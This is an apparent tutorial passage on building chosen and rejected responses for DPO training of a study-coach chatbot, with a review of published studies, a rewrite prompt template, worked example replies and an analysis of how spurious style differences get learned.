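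In another test, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of a persona's replies it found with how often its labels were right. The maximum score is 1. The last row comes from a judge that compared replies from the two versions.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
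|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized after the DPO stage (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized after the full method (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full method judged more coherent than the DPO stage | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The DPO stage therefore produces a character that usually persists after a first reply in another voice. The full method, which adds an SFT stage, scored highest. The DPO stage itself used a loss with two added terms, so plain DPO might do worse. GLM 4.5 Air also judged coherence, so self-preference may have helped the trained models. This would matter most in the comparison with prompted models, which the full method won 89% of the time with Llama and 57% with Gemma. It would matter less in the last row of the table, because both versions had learned from the same teacher.

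Maiya and colleagues report results on general ability only for the full method. They ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that only a deliberately harmful persona had lost ability. For Llama with the loving persona, no score fell by more than 2.2 points. But Qwen with the same persona fell from 54.7 to 47.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and rose from 59.5 to 70.0 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. Both changes are several times the standard error. All five benchmarks score the probability of fixed answers, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at explaining things in conversation.

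### The policy's own replies

If the coach writes its own chosen responses, no other model's style enters the data. The developer puts the criteria in the prompt, samples several replies, keeps one that meets them, and removes the criteria from the prompt before training. The coach can already follow the criteria when prompted with them, and DPO trains it to do so by default.

The drawback is that some attempts fail. If the prompted coach passes both criteria 30% of the time, four samples would give at least one passing reply in 76% of conversations (1 − 0.7⁴), and eight samples in 94%. These figures assume that every conversation is equally hard, but the coach might almost always pass with a student who asks about flashcards and almost never with one who is angry about a grade. Discarding the conversations without a passing reply would then remove the cases where the coach most needs training.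 The coach also can't demonstrate anything it hasn't learned, such as a better way to study organic chemistry.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili, compares two ways of building preference pairs to train a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen response came from a collection of human-written refusals, and the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary reply. In the second, the team used a system prompt to make the SFT model refuse, and used that refusal as the chosen response.

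The human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. The self-written ones taught it to refuse unsafe requests without either side effect, so the team used those. Li and colleagues explain the difference by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model, per token:

```
perplexity = exp( −log π(y|x) / number of tokens )
```

The 80-token coaching reply with a log-probability of −55 has a perplexity of e^(55/80), or about 2. A human-written reply of the same length with a log-probability of −160 would have a perplexity of about 7.4. Training has to change the weights more to make the human-written reply likely, and those changes can affect other replies too.

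Their example suggests another explanation. Asked how to create a computer virus, the human writer apologizes, says they can't answer for now and invites another question. The model's own refusal names computer viruses and declines to give steps for making them. The human refusal would fit any question, so a model that learns it could easily repeat it in answer to harmless ones. Li and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of a text's perplexity from the effect of its vagueness. The coach's developer can guard against both by avoiding stock sentences. Ending every chosen response with a handwritten sentence such as "What will you try first?" would teach the coach to use it everywhere.

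High perplexity evidently doesn't make training fail, since Maiya and colleagues trained on text from a model of a different family. They also limited the drift with the divergence penalty and followed DPO with SFT on text the student model generated.

### Rewriting an existing reply

Rewriting an existing response takes one model call per pair, because the original can be the rejected response and the rewrite the chosen one. The two responses share most of their content, so training concentrates on what the rewrite changed. The drawback is that training does little to reinforce the shared content, even if it is the most useful part of the reply.

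Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, started with patients' online questions to doctors and the doctors' answers, which were often brief and flat. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 exchanges so that the patient expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor soothed that emotion while keeping the original information. They used the soothing answer as the chosen response and the doctor's original answer as the rejected one.

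They trained Llama 3.2 1B on these data with DPO, and separately with SFT on the soothing versions alone. A model specialized in emotions scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were. They measured medical knowledge with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of a reply's words that also occur in a reference text.

| Model | Emotional support (0 to 1) | Overlap with the doctor's answer | Overlap with the soothing version |
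|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Untrained, with a prompt asking for empathy | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |

DPO produced the most comforting replies, but the prompt alone produced 0.10 of the 0.13 improvement. DPO's replies overlapped less with both references than SFT's did. Tsai and Chen suggest that DPO had little to learn about the medical knowledge because both replies in each pair already contained it. SFT, by contrast, imitates the whole reply.

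The sample replies contain errors that word overlap can't detect, because a wrong diagnosis may share most of its words with a right one. One patient describes burning pain in the feet and asks whether the nerves are dead or only damaged. The SFT model's reply mentions neuropathy, suggests an MRI scan and names two drugs. The DPO model's reply promises support and an appointment but includes nothing specific about the pain. In another case, the DPO model's reply offers to prescribe HIV drugs to a patient who has repeatedly tested negative. The SFT model's reply includes a nonsensical statement about HIV, so DPO isn't the only problem with a model this small.

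If a model rewrites the coach's flat replies to add a good closing question, the coach could learn to ask questions and give less advice. The developer should therefore check separately how useful the advice is, before and after training. It also helps to rewrite the coach's own replies rather than a tutor's, because most of the wording then stays close to what the coach would write.

### How good the chosen responses need to be

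A stronger model is worth paying for only if improving the chosen responses improves the policy. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether it does, although both trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which its developers had trained only by imitation.

Pan and colleagues collected five replies to each of 41,633 prompts and used a reward model to sort them into five tiers, from best to worst. They then varied the tiers of the chosen and rejected responses independently. The last column shows the average of their results for knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and following precise instructions.

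| Chosen / rejected tier | Mean reward of chosen | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

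Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while worsening the rejected responses from high to worst added only 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so they ran further tests to separate the two effects. When the gap was nearly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points.

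Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a difference in quality between two responses can teach a model even when both are mediocre. They compared their method with the Tülu 3 recipe, in which models with up to 72 billion parameters write the responses and GPT-4o scores them for about $10,000. They kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge. They also tried two weaker pairs of models.

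| Training pairs | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The pairs from the two small Qwen models matched the original recipe with about 6% as much computation to generate the data. In a related experiment, SFT on replies from weaker models lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same replies, paired with even weaker ones, raised it to 64.5. Geng and colleagues also found that a gap in quality can push a model past the chosen responses; one model learned to write far more bold headings than they contained.

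Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, gave smaller gains. Once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model being trained, better ones made little difference. They describe this as a quality threshold.

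Such a threshold would reconcile the studies if Pan and colleagues' lower tiers were worse than the replies Tülu-3-8B-SFT writes itself. We can't check this directly, because they published reward scores for the tiers but not for the model's own replies. Their results make it doubtful, though, because AlpacaEval rose by another 5.6 points between the high and best tiers, with no sign of leveling off. The threshold could explain that rise only if the model's own replies were better than the high tier, which seems unlikely for a model that scored 12.7 before DPO.

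The choice of benchmarks explains more of the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' data, the quality of the chosen responses made a difference of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but an average of 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks. AlpacaEval is one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged, so a ten-point change on it would move their average by less than one point.

Qwen 2.5 3B is also weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model in training, only on average. On AlpacaEval it scores 17.8 to Tülu's 12.2, so Tülu's rise to 36.1 after DPO doesn't show that weak chosen responses are enough. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, provides better evidence. The 3B model scores 64.0 there, and DPO with its responses raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Responses from a weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one on some skills, even below the supposed threshold.

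The threshold therefore explains the results for low-quality chosen responses, which both studies found limit the gains, but not the AlpacaEval results for high-quality ones. A study coach's manners are closer to AlpacaEval's open-ended requests than to mathematics problems, so its developer has some reason to follow Pan and colleagues and pay for better chosen responses. But neither study trained on a narrow criterion such as a closing question, and a reply with a high reward score can still fail such a criterion.

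A small model used as a source can also have weaknesses that its average score doesn't reflect. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1 on average). After DPO on pairs of their replies, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The smaller Qwen model's greater resistance can explain only part of this drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 pairs.

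### Selecting the replies to keep

Developers can set a minimum score for the chosen response and a minimum gap between its score and the rejected response's. For its safety data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept a pair only if the judge scored the best response above 3 and the worst at least one point lower. It also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

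Selecting pairs more strictly can reduce training time. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which used reasoning tasks, DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500, and 1,000 pairs were enough for some improvement. The most useful measure of quality was how well each reasoning step followed from the previous one. The pairs with the largest differences may also have had the best chosen responses, so the result doesn't show whether the difference or the quality of the chosen response matters more.

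Each chosen response for the coach must at least pass both criteria and give sound advice. The developer could sample eight replies per conversation from the coach itself, with the criteria in its prompt. If none passes, a stronger model could rewrite the best attempt, changing as little as possible. This keeps the difficult conversations in the data and most of the wording close to the coach's own. Before training on the full set, reading 50 of the rewritten replies next to 50 of the coach's can reveal habits that appear only in the rewrites, such as praising every question, which the coach may learn.

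## Writing rejected responses against a criterion

Each chosen response needs a rejected response to the same conversation that fails a criterion. A model can edit the chosen response until it fails, or write a failing reply from scratch. The developer can also sample the coach's ordinary replies and keep the failures, or use whatever a weaker or uninstructed model writes. Each of these methods gives the developer less control than the one before over how the two responses differ. Editing gives the cleanest contrast, but an edited reply may show a failure that the coach never commits, and such a pair has little effect on the coach's behavior.

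### Four sources of failing replies

An edit changes only the part of the chosen response that meets the criterion. To make the coach's reply flat, for example, a model replaces the closing question with more advice and copies the rest. Any opening words the two responses share cancel in the margin, so training acts only from the first changed word onward. The edits need to vary, because if every flat reply ended with "Good luck", the coach could learn to avoid those words without learning to ask questions.

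When a model writes the whole failing reply, it changes more than the developer asked for. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) limited this problem in *RLCD*, an early version of this method, by using two nearly identical prompts, one for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply. They labeled the first reply as better without checking it. They advise making the prompts differ as much as possible in the desired quality and as little as possible in wording, and found that keeping the wording similar often deserved more attention.

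They used the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, not for DPO. People then compared the results with those of an older method, in which a model writes two replies to the same prompt and scores them. They rated the two methods on a scale where the ratings add up to 9. When LLaMA 7B produced the data, the contrasting prompts scored 5.62 on harmlessness and the older method scored 3.38. With LLaMA 30B, the gap narrowed to 4.71 against 4.29, perhaps because the larger model was better at telling two similar replies apart.

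A negative prompt sometimes fails to produce the worse reply, because models don't always follow instructions and sampling is random. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore adds a scoring step before DPO.

The wording of the prompt used to write rejected responses can also introduce a second flaw by accident. Leong and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, needed unengaging replies as examples for a prompt, so they asked a model for "laconic and passive" ones and kept the three with the largest gap in engagingness score. This method suits examples in a prompt, which should be obvious. In the coach's preference pairs, however, laconic replies would be short as well as unengaging, and rejecting them would teach the coach to write longer replies.

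Sampling the coach's own replies yields failures it actually makes, but the developer has to find them. In the failure profile above, 62% of replies exceeded 75 words and 34% lacked a good closing question. If these faults were independent, only 13% of replies would fail on engagement alone, and sampling eight replies per conversation would produce at least one such reply in about 67% of conversations.

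In *EULER*, Bonino, Sanmartino and colleagues used sampled replies to train a Socratic tutor, which guides students with questions instead of giving answers. They prompted Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to act as the tutor and sampled five replies to each conversation. GPT-4o scored the replies on four points: whether they asked a question, stayed on topic, helped the student and avoided revealing the answer. The best reply became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one, regardless of which points lowered its score.

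They trained a separate tutor on each of three datasets, with 500 to 650 pairs per dataset. On 100 test conversations from each dataset, the tutors scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1. GPT-4o also gave these scores, so they partly measure how well the tutors learned what GPT-4o scores highly. Its scores did correlate with those of two people (0.78).

In longer conversations, a tuned tutor drifted off topic and kept asking questions after the student had found the answer. Bonino and colleagues attribute this to training on single replies. The scoring may have contributed, since it rewarded a question in every reply, even when the conversation was finished. The study coach therefore needs some pairs in which the student says goodbye and the rejected response asks another question.

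Using a weaker or uninstructed model to write the rejected responses takes the least work, because the developer doesn't have to describe a failure or search for one. Geng and colleagues used a smaller model's replies, and Maiya and colleagues used the student model's ordinary ones. But many such replies will pass the criterion. If the coach's ordinary replies were the rejected responses, 66% of them would already end with a good question. Those pairs would teach the coach nothing about engagement and would mostly reflect other differences between the writers.

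### A prompt for scripted failures, and a check

The prompts that Chen and colleagues used to produce flawed counseling replies are a good example to follow because they describe both the flaw and the qualities the reply should keep. For instance, a counselor who abandons the client's goal must remain warm, and one who argues must sound well-meaning. The template below does the same for the coach.

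```
Below are a conversation between a student and a study coach,
and a good reply from the coach. Rewrite the reply so that it
fails one criterion and still meets all the others.
```

Criterion to fail: {full wording, with its exceptions}
How to fail it: {one failure from the failure profile}
Criteria to keep: {full wording of each}

- Change as little as possible. Copy the rest word for word.
- Write what a well-meaning coach might write on a bad day.
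  Keep the advice correct and the tone friendly.
- Keep the word count within 10% of the original, unless the
  criterion to fail is about length.
- Do not mention the criterion or hint that the reply is flawed.
- If the criterion does not apply here, write only SKIP.

Conversation: {conversation}
Good reply: {chosen response}

Write only the new reply.
```

For engagement, the line on how to fail might read "ends with one more piece of advice instead of a question or task". For conciseness, it might read "opens by restating the student's message, then makes one point twice". To have the model write a failing reply from scratch, the developer can delete the good reply and the rule about copying, and replace "Rewrite the reply" with "Write a reply".

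A separate model call should then check both responses without seeing these instructions:

1. A program counts the words in each response.
2. The judge reads one response at a time and marks every criterion as "pass", "fail" or "does not apply", quoting the words that decide it.
3. The judge also marks wrong advice, rudeness and anything off topic.
4. The developer keeps the pair only if the chosen response has no failures and the rejected one fails the target criterion alone.

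The last step is strict enough to catch mistakes that are easy to overlook. For example, a flat reply that ends with "Good luck on Friday!" also fails on conciseness, because that sentence adds no advice, reason or question.

Checking generated rejected responses can remove a lot of data. Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024), in *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4 write bad tutoring questions for students who were debugging code. In a separate call, GPT-4 classified 27% of them as good questions and 1% as unrelated to the problem. They dropped both groups, because good questions can't serve as rejected responses and unrelated ones are too easy to tell apart from good ones. With 72% of the questions kept, producing 2,000 pairs would take about 2,800 attempts. If GPT-4's classifications were right, skipping the check would have trained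 the tutor against acceptable questions in more than a quarter of the pairs.

### One turn with four rejected replies

Suppose a student writes that an essay on the causes of the First World War is due on Friday, and that despite six pages of notes they still can't write the first sentence. This chosen response has 62 words and meets both criteria:

> Six pages of notes can make starting harder, because every fact seems to need a place. You could put the notes away for five minutes and write one sentence that answers the essay question from memory. It can be clumsy, since you'll rewrite it after you've drafted the paragraphs. Which cause would you name first if a friend asked you why the war began?

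The flat reply keeps the first three sentences and replaces the question with advice of the same length:

> Six pages of notes can make starting harder, because every fact seems to need a place. You could put the notes away for five minutes and write one sentence that answers the essay question from memory. It can be clumsy, since you'll rewrite it once you have the paragraphs. The introduction can wait, because it's easier to write after the rest of the essay.

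The padded reply keeps the whole chosen response and adds three sentences that contribute nothing new:

> I'm sorry to hear that you still can't write the first sentence of your history essay, especially with Friday so close. Six pages of notes can make starting harder, because every fact seems to need a place. When there are that many notes, it is difficult to know where to begin. Put the notes away for five minutes and write one sentence that answers the essay question from memory. Try not to look at the notes while you write it. It can be clumsy, since you will rewrite it once the paragraphs exist. Which cause would you name first if a friend asked you why the war began?

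A reply with both faults is the padded one with the flat reply's last sentence in place of the question. The absurdly bad reply is what a model might write if the prompt asked only for a terrible coach:

> Ugh, another essay. Just copy something off the internet and stop bothering me.

| Rejected reply | Words | Engagement | Conciseness | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 62 | Fail | Pass | None |
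| Padded | 108 | Pass | Fail | None |
| Flat and padded | 108 | Fail | Fail | None |
| Absurdly bad | 13 | Fail | Fail | Rude, recommends cheating |

The two responses in the flat pair share their first 47 words, which cancel, so training compares only the endings. It makes a question about the student's essay more likely after this advice, relative to another piece of advice. On its own, the pair also trains the coach not to recommend leaving the introduction until last, even though that is good advice. Across thousands of pairs with different endings, such side effects should mostly average out, whereas the rejected response lacks a question in every pair.

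The two replies in the padded pair differ from the first word onward. Training on this pair makes the apologetic opening and the two sentences that repeat a point less likely. The sentences that both replies share now follow different text, so their effects on training cancel only approximately. Both replies end with the same question, so the pair has little effect on engagement.

The pair with both faults is less precise, because the loss contains a single margin and the policy can widen it by correcting either fault. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the padding by 30, with no other change. The margin is then 3, and the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, although the coach has learned nothing about questions. With separate flat and padded pairs, progress on one fault wouldn't reduce the weight on the pair for the other.

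The coach would almost never write the absurdly bad reply, and the policy can widen the margin just by making rude words even less likely. The chosen response is also almost five times as long as the rejected one, so this pair favors longer replies when the coach already writes too much.

### Building failures by type

A model asked only for "a bad reply" tends to produce the same few faults. Ashok Kumar and Lan instead specified four types of bad tutoring question. An irrelevant question leads away from the bug, a repeated one has already come up, a direct one reveals the bug, and a premature one suggests a fix before the student has found the problem. For example, when a student's code misused Python's pop() method, the premature question was whether they had considered remove() instead.

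GPT-4 wrote a question of each type for every tutoring turn, explaining its reasoning first. Ashok Kumar and Lan paired each good question from the original dataset with every bad one that remained after the check, which gave 2,500 pairs. They trained Code Llama 7B with SFT on the good questions and then with DPO on the pairs.

When each model wrote one question per turn, DPO raised the similarity in meaning to the good questions from 36.8 to 40.3, while the overlap in wording hardly changed (17.2 and 17.1). With five questions per turn, both measures rose by about one point. The gains are modest, and neither measure reflects how often the tutor still asks a bad question. DPO also trained the model on the good questions again, which may account for part of the improvement.

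Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *In Dialogues We Learn*, took their types from the mistakes of their own model. They wanted it to speak as a particular person after reading that person's past conversations. After supervised training, it still contradicted known facts about the person, invented new ones and confused the person with their conversation partner. They constructed an example of each mistake without asking a model to write badly:

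- For an inconsistent reply, they replaced a fact in the chosen response, so that a farmer in a small town became a spaceman in a small town.
- For a fabricated reply, they took a similar sentence from elsewhere in the dataset that contained personal facts missing from the person's conversations.
- For a swapped reply, they used the conversation partner's most similar sentence, so that the farmer now lived in New York.

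These replies, which they call criterion samples, were not ordinary rejected responses. They formed a middle rank between the chosen and rejected ones in a modified loss:

```
loss = DPO loss (chosen, rejected)
     + penalty if the middle reply outranks the chosen one
     + penalty if the rejected reply outranks the middle one
```

The ranking uses the same reward as DPO, and each penalty is zero when the order is right. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B on film dialogue. BLEU measures overlap with the real reply, and the other two columns measure consistency with the person.

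| Training | BLEU | Persona F1 | Persona similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 31.25 | 18.98 | 21.12 |
| Supervised, then plain DPO | 31.58 | 17.76 | 21.79 |
| Supervised, then DPO with the middle rank | 32.56 | 19.67 | 22.88 |

Plain DPO barely helped, and it lowered one of the persona scores. The version with the middle rank did better on all three measures, but it changed both the data and the loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same replies would have worked as rejected responses in plain DPO.

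Their types do suggest a failure that the study coach's closing question can't reveal. The engagement criterion requires a reference to something specific the student said, and a model may get that reference wrong. A rejected response could mention a chemistry essay when the student is writing about history, or "the exam you mentioned" when the student mentioned none. If such errors appear in the failure profile, they should have their own preference pairs.

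### Repairing the policy's own failures

An edit can also remove a flaw instead of adding one. In the rewriting method described earlier, the policy's own flawed reply becomes the rejected response and a repaired version becomes the chosen one, so the rejected response contains a mistake that the policy actually makes.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues developed an early version, called CLAIR, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They sampled replies from Llama 3 8B Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo revise them for clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. They argued for small changes because two independently written replies differ in many irrelevant ways, and training can't separate those differences from the ones that matter.

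They compared four datasets of 32,000 pairs and measured the percentage of distinct tokens that the two responses shared.

| How they made the pairs | Shared tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the policy's reply | 43% |
| A judge picks between two of the policy's replies | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new reply, preferred to the policy's | 24% |
| A judge picks between other models' replies | 18% |

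The revised pairs gave the best results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. The most informative comparison is with pairs whose chosen responses GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, because the same strong model wrote the chosen responses in both datasets. Even in the revised pairs, the two responses shared less than half their tokens, only slightly more than two ordinary samples from the policy do. The two responses in the flat study-coach pair share 69% of their distinct words. CLAIR revised each reply for general quality, which requires more changes than revising for one criterion.

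In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repaired narrower faults. They built a Chinese dataset of conversations that support students with everyday worries in six stages, from building trust to summarizing what the student will do. They first trained four open models, with 9 to 14 billion parameters, on 12,445 example conversations. A judge then flagged faults in the trained models' replies. The researchers used each flawed reply as a rejected response and a targeted rewrite as the chosen one, producing 1,849 pairs.

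The instructions for the rewrites cover five kinds of fault:

| Fault | The rewrite should | The rewrite must not |
|---|---|---|
| Misses what the student said | Return to the student's explicit words | Guess at feelings, motives or new facts |
| Skips over the emotion | Acknowledge it before moving on | Preach or over-explain |
| Gives advice that is hard to follow | Offer one small step for right now | Become a checklist |
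| Sounds scripted | Say what a mature adult would say | Use rituals or elaborate metaphors |
| Uses unnatural language | Use plain, conversational Chinese | Try to sound literary |

Every rewrite also had to repair only one fault, stay close to the original length, keep to the same stage and add no new facts or risks. In one example, a student has studied all week, done badly in an exam and doesn't want to talk to anyone. The rejected response tells the student to list the wrong answers and make a new study plan. The chosen response says that it makes sense to be upset after so much work.

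The results below are averages over the four models. The last row counts conversations with a serious fault, such as a safety risk or an invented fact.

| Measure | Untrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of replies (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.82 | 3.99 |
| Replies that fit the expected stage | 42.4% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| Conversations with a serious fault | 20.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO added 0.17 points of quality, with gains in all four models. The rate of serious faults changed by half a percentage point, which is too small to interpret because it is less than one of the 120 test conversations. In GLM-4 9B the rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, or by about one conversation. The same scoring system selected the faults to repair and judged the results, which favors DPO. But Wang and colleagues trained cautiously, with a beta of 0.7 and one pass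 through the data, so stronger training might have changed more.

The pairs were also less focused than the instructions suggest. The judge flagged only 39% of the rejected responses on a single dimension, 5% on two and 56% on three. When a response has three faults, a rewrite that repairs one leaves the other two in the chosen response, while a rewrite that repairs all three produces a pair that no longer isolates the target.

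A reply from the coach that is both long and flat presents the same choice. Adding only a question teaches engagement alone, but the chosen response is still too long. That does little harm in plain DPO, because both responses are long. It would do harm with the extra SFT term that Maiya and colleagues used, which raises the probability of the entire chosen response. The developer can instead make two pairs. The first rejects the original in favor of a shorter version that is still flat, and the second rejects that version in favor of a short one with a question. The chosen response in the first pair is still flat, so this solution also suits only plain DPO.

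### Why scripted failures can have no effect

Training against replies that the coach hardly ever writes, such as curt ones, is largely wasted. Suppose a good type makes up 60% of the coach's replies, training eliminates a bad type completely, and all the others grow in proportion:

```
new share = old share / (1 − share removed)

bad type at 0.1%:   0.60 / 0.999 = 0.6006
bad type at 19%:    0.60 / 0.81  = 0.74
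```

Eliminating a type of reply that occurs 0.1% of the time raises the good type's share from 60% to only 60.06%. In the failure profile, 19% of replies end without any invitation, and eliminating those would raise the good type's share to 74%.

The loss and margin curves look healthy in both cases, because the policy can always make an improbable reply even less probable. Chen and colleagues saw no change in behavior from scripted failures alone, though the small weight updates in that pilot could also explain the result.

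Other studies did get results from scripted failures, probably because their models were prone to those failures. RLCD trained a base LLaMA model, which had no previous safety training and must have written harmful replies fairly often. Ashok Kumar and Lan took their four failure types from an earlier study of invalid questions generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result depends on how often the policy commits a type of failure, and a scripted reply can belong to a common type even if the policy would never produce its exact words. For example, the flat reply about the war essay ends with advice, as do many of the coach's own replies. The same weights produce all these endings, so what the model learns from the scripted one can carry over to the others.

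This explanation fits the evidence but is untested. None of these studies compared scripted and sampled failures of the same type with the same training settings, so they don't show how much is lost by using scripted ones.

An average failure rate can also be misleading. A coach that writes the student's essay in 0.1% of all conversations may do so in 30% of those where the student begs for it. DPO changes the probability of replies to a given conversation, so pairs from those conversations can reduce a failure that is common there. The developer should measure the failure rate on the kind of conversation that provokes the failure before deciding it is too rare to train against.

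Perplexity is a quick check on replies written from scratch. If the coach's own replies have a perplexity of about 2 and the scripted failures have a perplexity of 15, the scripted ones are probably unlike anything the coach writes. For edited replies, the developer should compute perplexity over only the changed words, because the copied text would hide the difference.

### Which source to use

For failures that the coach makes often, it is best to start from its own replies and change only what is needed to fix the failure. Long replies are an obvious example, because they are plentiful and contain the coach's particular kinds of padding, which a scripted reply might miss.

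Editing the chosen response is better than sampling when the coach's faults usually occur together. If nearly all its flat replies are also long, sampling will seldom produce one that fails on engagement alone, but editing can produce one for every conversation. Editing also makes sense when good chosen responses already exist and the developer knows from the failure profile which endings to imitate.

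Some failures, such as writing the student's essay, involve the whole reply and can't be produced by a small edit. The developer can instead prompt a model for the complete failing reply, using conversations in which the coach is likely to give in, and add any real examples that turn up. Prompting is also useful for a serious failure that is too rare to sample, as long as the developer doesn't expect the average reply to change visibly.

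Using a weaker or uninstructed model to write the rejected responses suits a developer who wants generally better replies rather than improvement on a particular criterion. It is too unreliable for engagement or conciseness, because the rejected responses may not differ enough from the chosen ones in that quality.

When two sources seem reasonable, a small trial can show which works better. The developer could train one version of the coach on 500 edited pairs and another on 500 repaired pairs, using the same conversations and settings, and then count how many of each version's replies still end without an invitation.

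## Removing unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses

A dataset can teach a model something the developer didn't intend even when every pair passes its checks. Suppose one model writes the coach's chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, which are flat replies without a closing question. The first model opens most replies with "That's really common" and stops at about 58 words. The second often says "don't worry" and usually runs to 70 words, which is still within the limit. These habits also separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the model trained with DPO learns from them as well as from the closing question. The same problem can arise when one model writes both sides from two prompts.

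### Why training learns any average difference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study the problem with a log-linear policy, which scores a reply by adding up weighted features:

```
π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

margin = β · (θ − θ_ref) · Δφ
Δφ     = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)
```

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the reply, and θ holds one weight for each. Some features are intended, such as a good closing question, and others are unintended, such as a stock opening. Since every pair starts with a weight of one half, the average gradient at the first step is

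```
∇ loss = −(β/2) · μ,     μ = average of Δφ over all pairs
```

Each feature's weight therefore moves in proportion to the average difference in that feature between the chosen and rejected responses. If 80% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones open with "That's really common", the average difference is 0.7. If all the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones end with a good question, that difference is 1. In the first step, the weight on the opening grows 70% as much as the weight on the question.

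Later steps can undo some of this. While margins remain small, the weights head toward the solution of

```
Σ (θ − θ_ref) = (2/β) · μ,     Σ = average of Δφ Δφᵀ
```

where the matrix Σ records how much the feature differences vary and how far they vary together. The table solves this for the coach's two features, assuming that their differences are independent across pairs. The first column allows for rejected responses that contain a good question by mistake.

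| Pairs that really differ in the question | Weight on the opening relative to the question, first step | The same, at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.56 |

When the question distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one in every pair, the opening ends up with no weight. This is an exception: Moya and colleagues prove that an unintended feature with a nonzero average difference generally keeps some weight. Developers also can't rely on it in practice, because they usually stop training long before the weights settle. The other rows show another reason to check the rejected responses. If a fifth of them contain a good question, the opening keeps more than half as much weight as the question.

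An unintended feature can also gain weight when its average difference is zero. Suppose the chosen response is longer in pairs where its question is much better than the rejected ending, and shorter where it is only slightly better. The differences in length cancel on average, but they still correlate with how much better the question is, so the solution gives length some weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style, acknowledges that this correlation remains.

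Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because it only estimates the same biased solution more precisely. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the bias does harm when the unintended feature stops correlating with quality. In a chat agent, it can do harm even while the two are correlated, since a coach that says "That's really common" to every student is a worse coach.

### The habits of two generators

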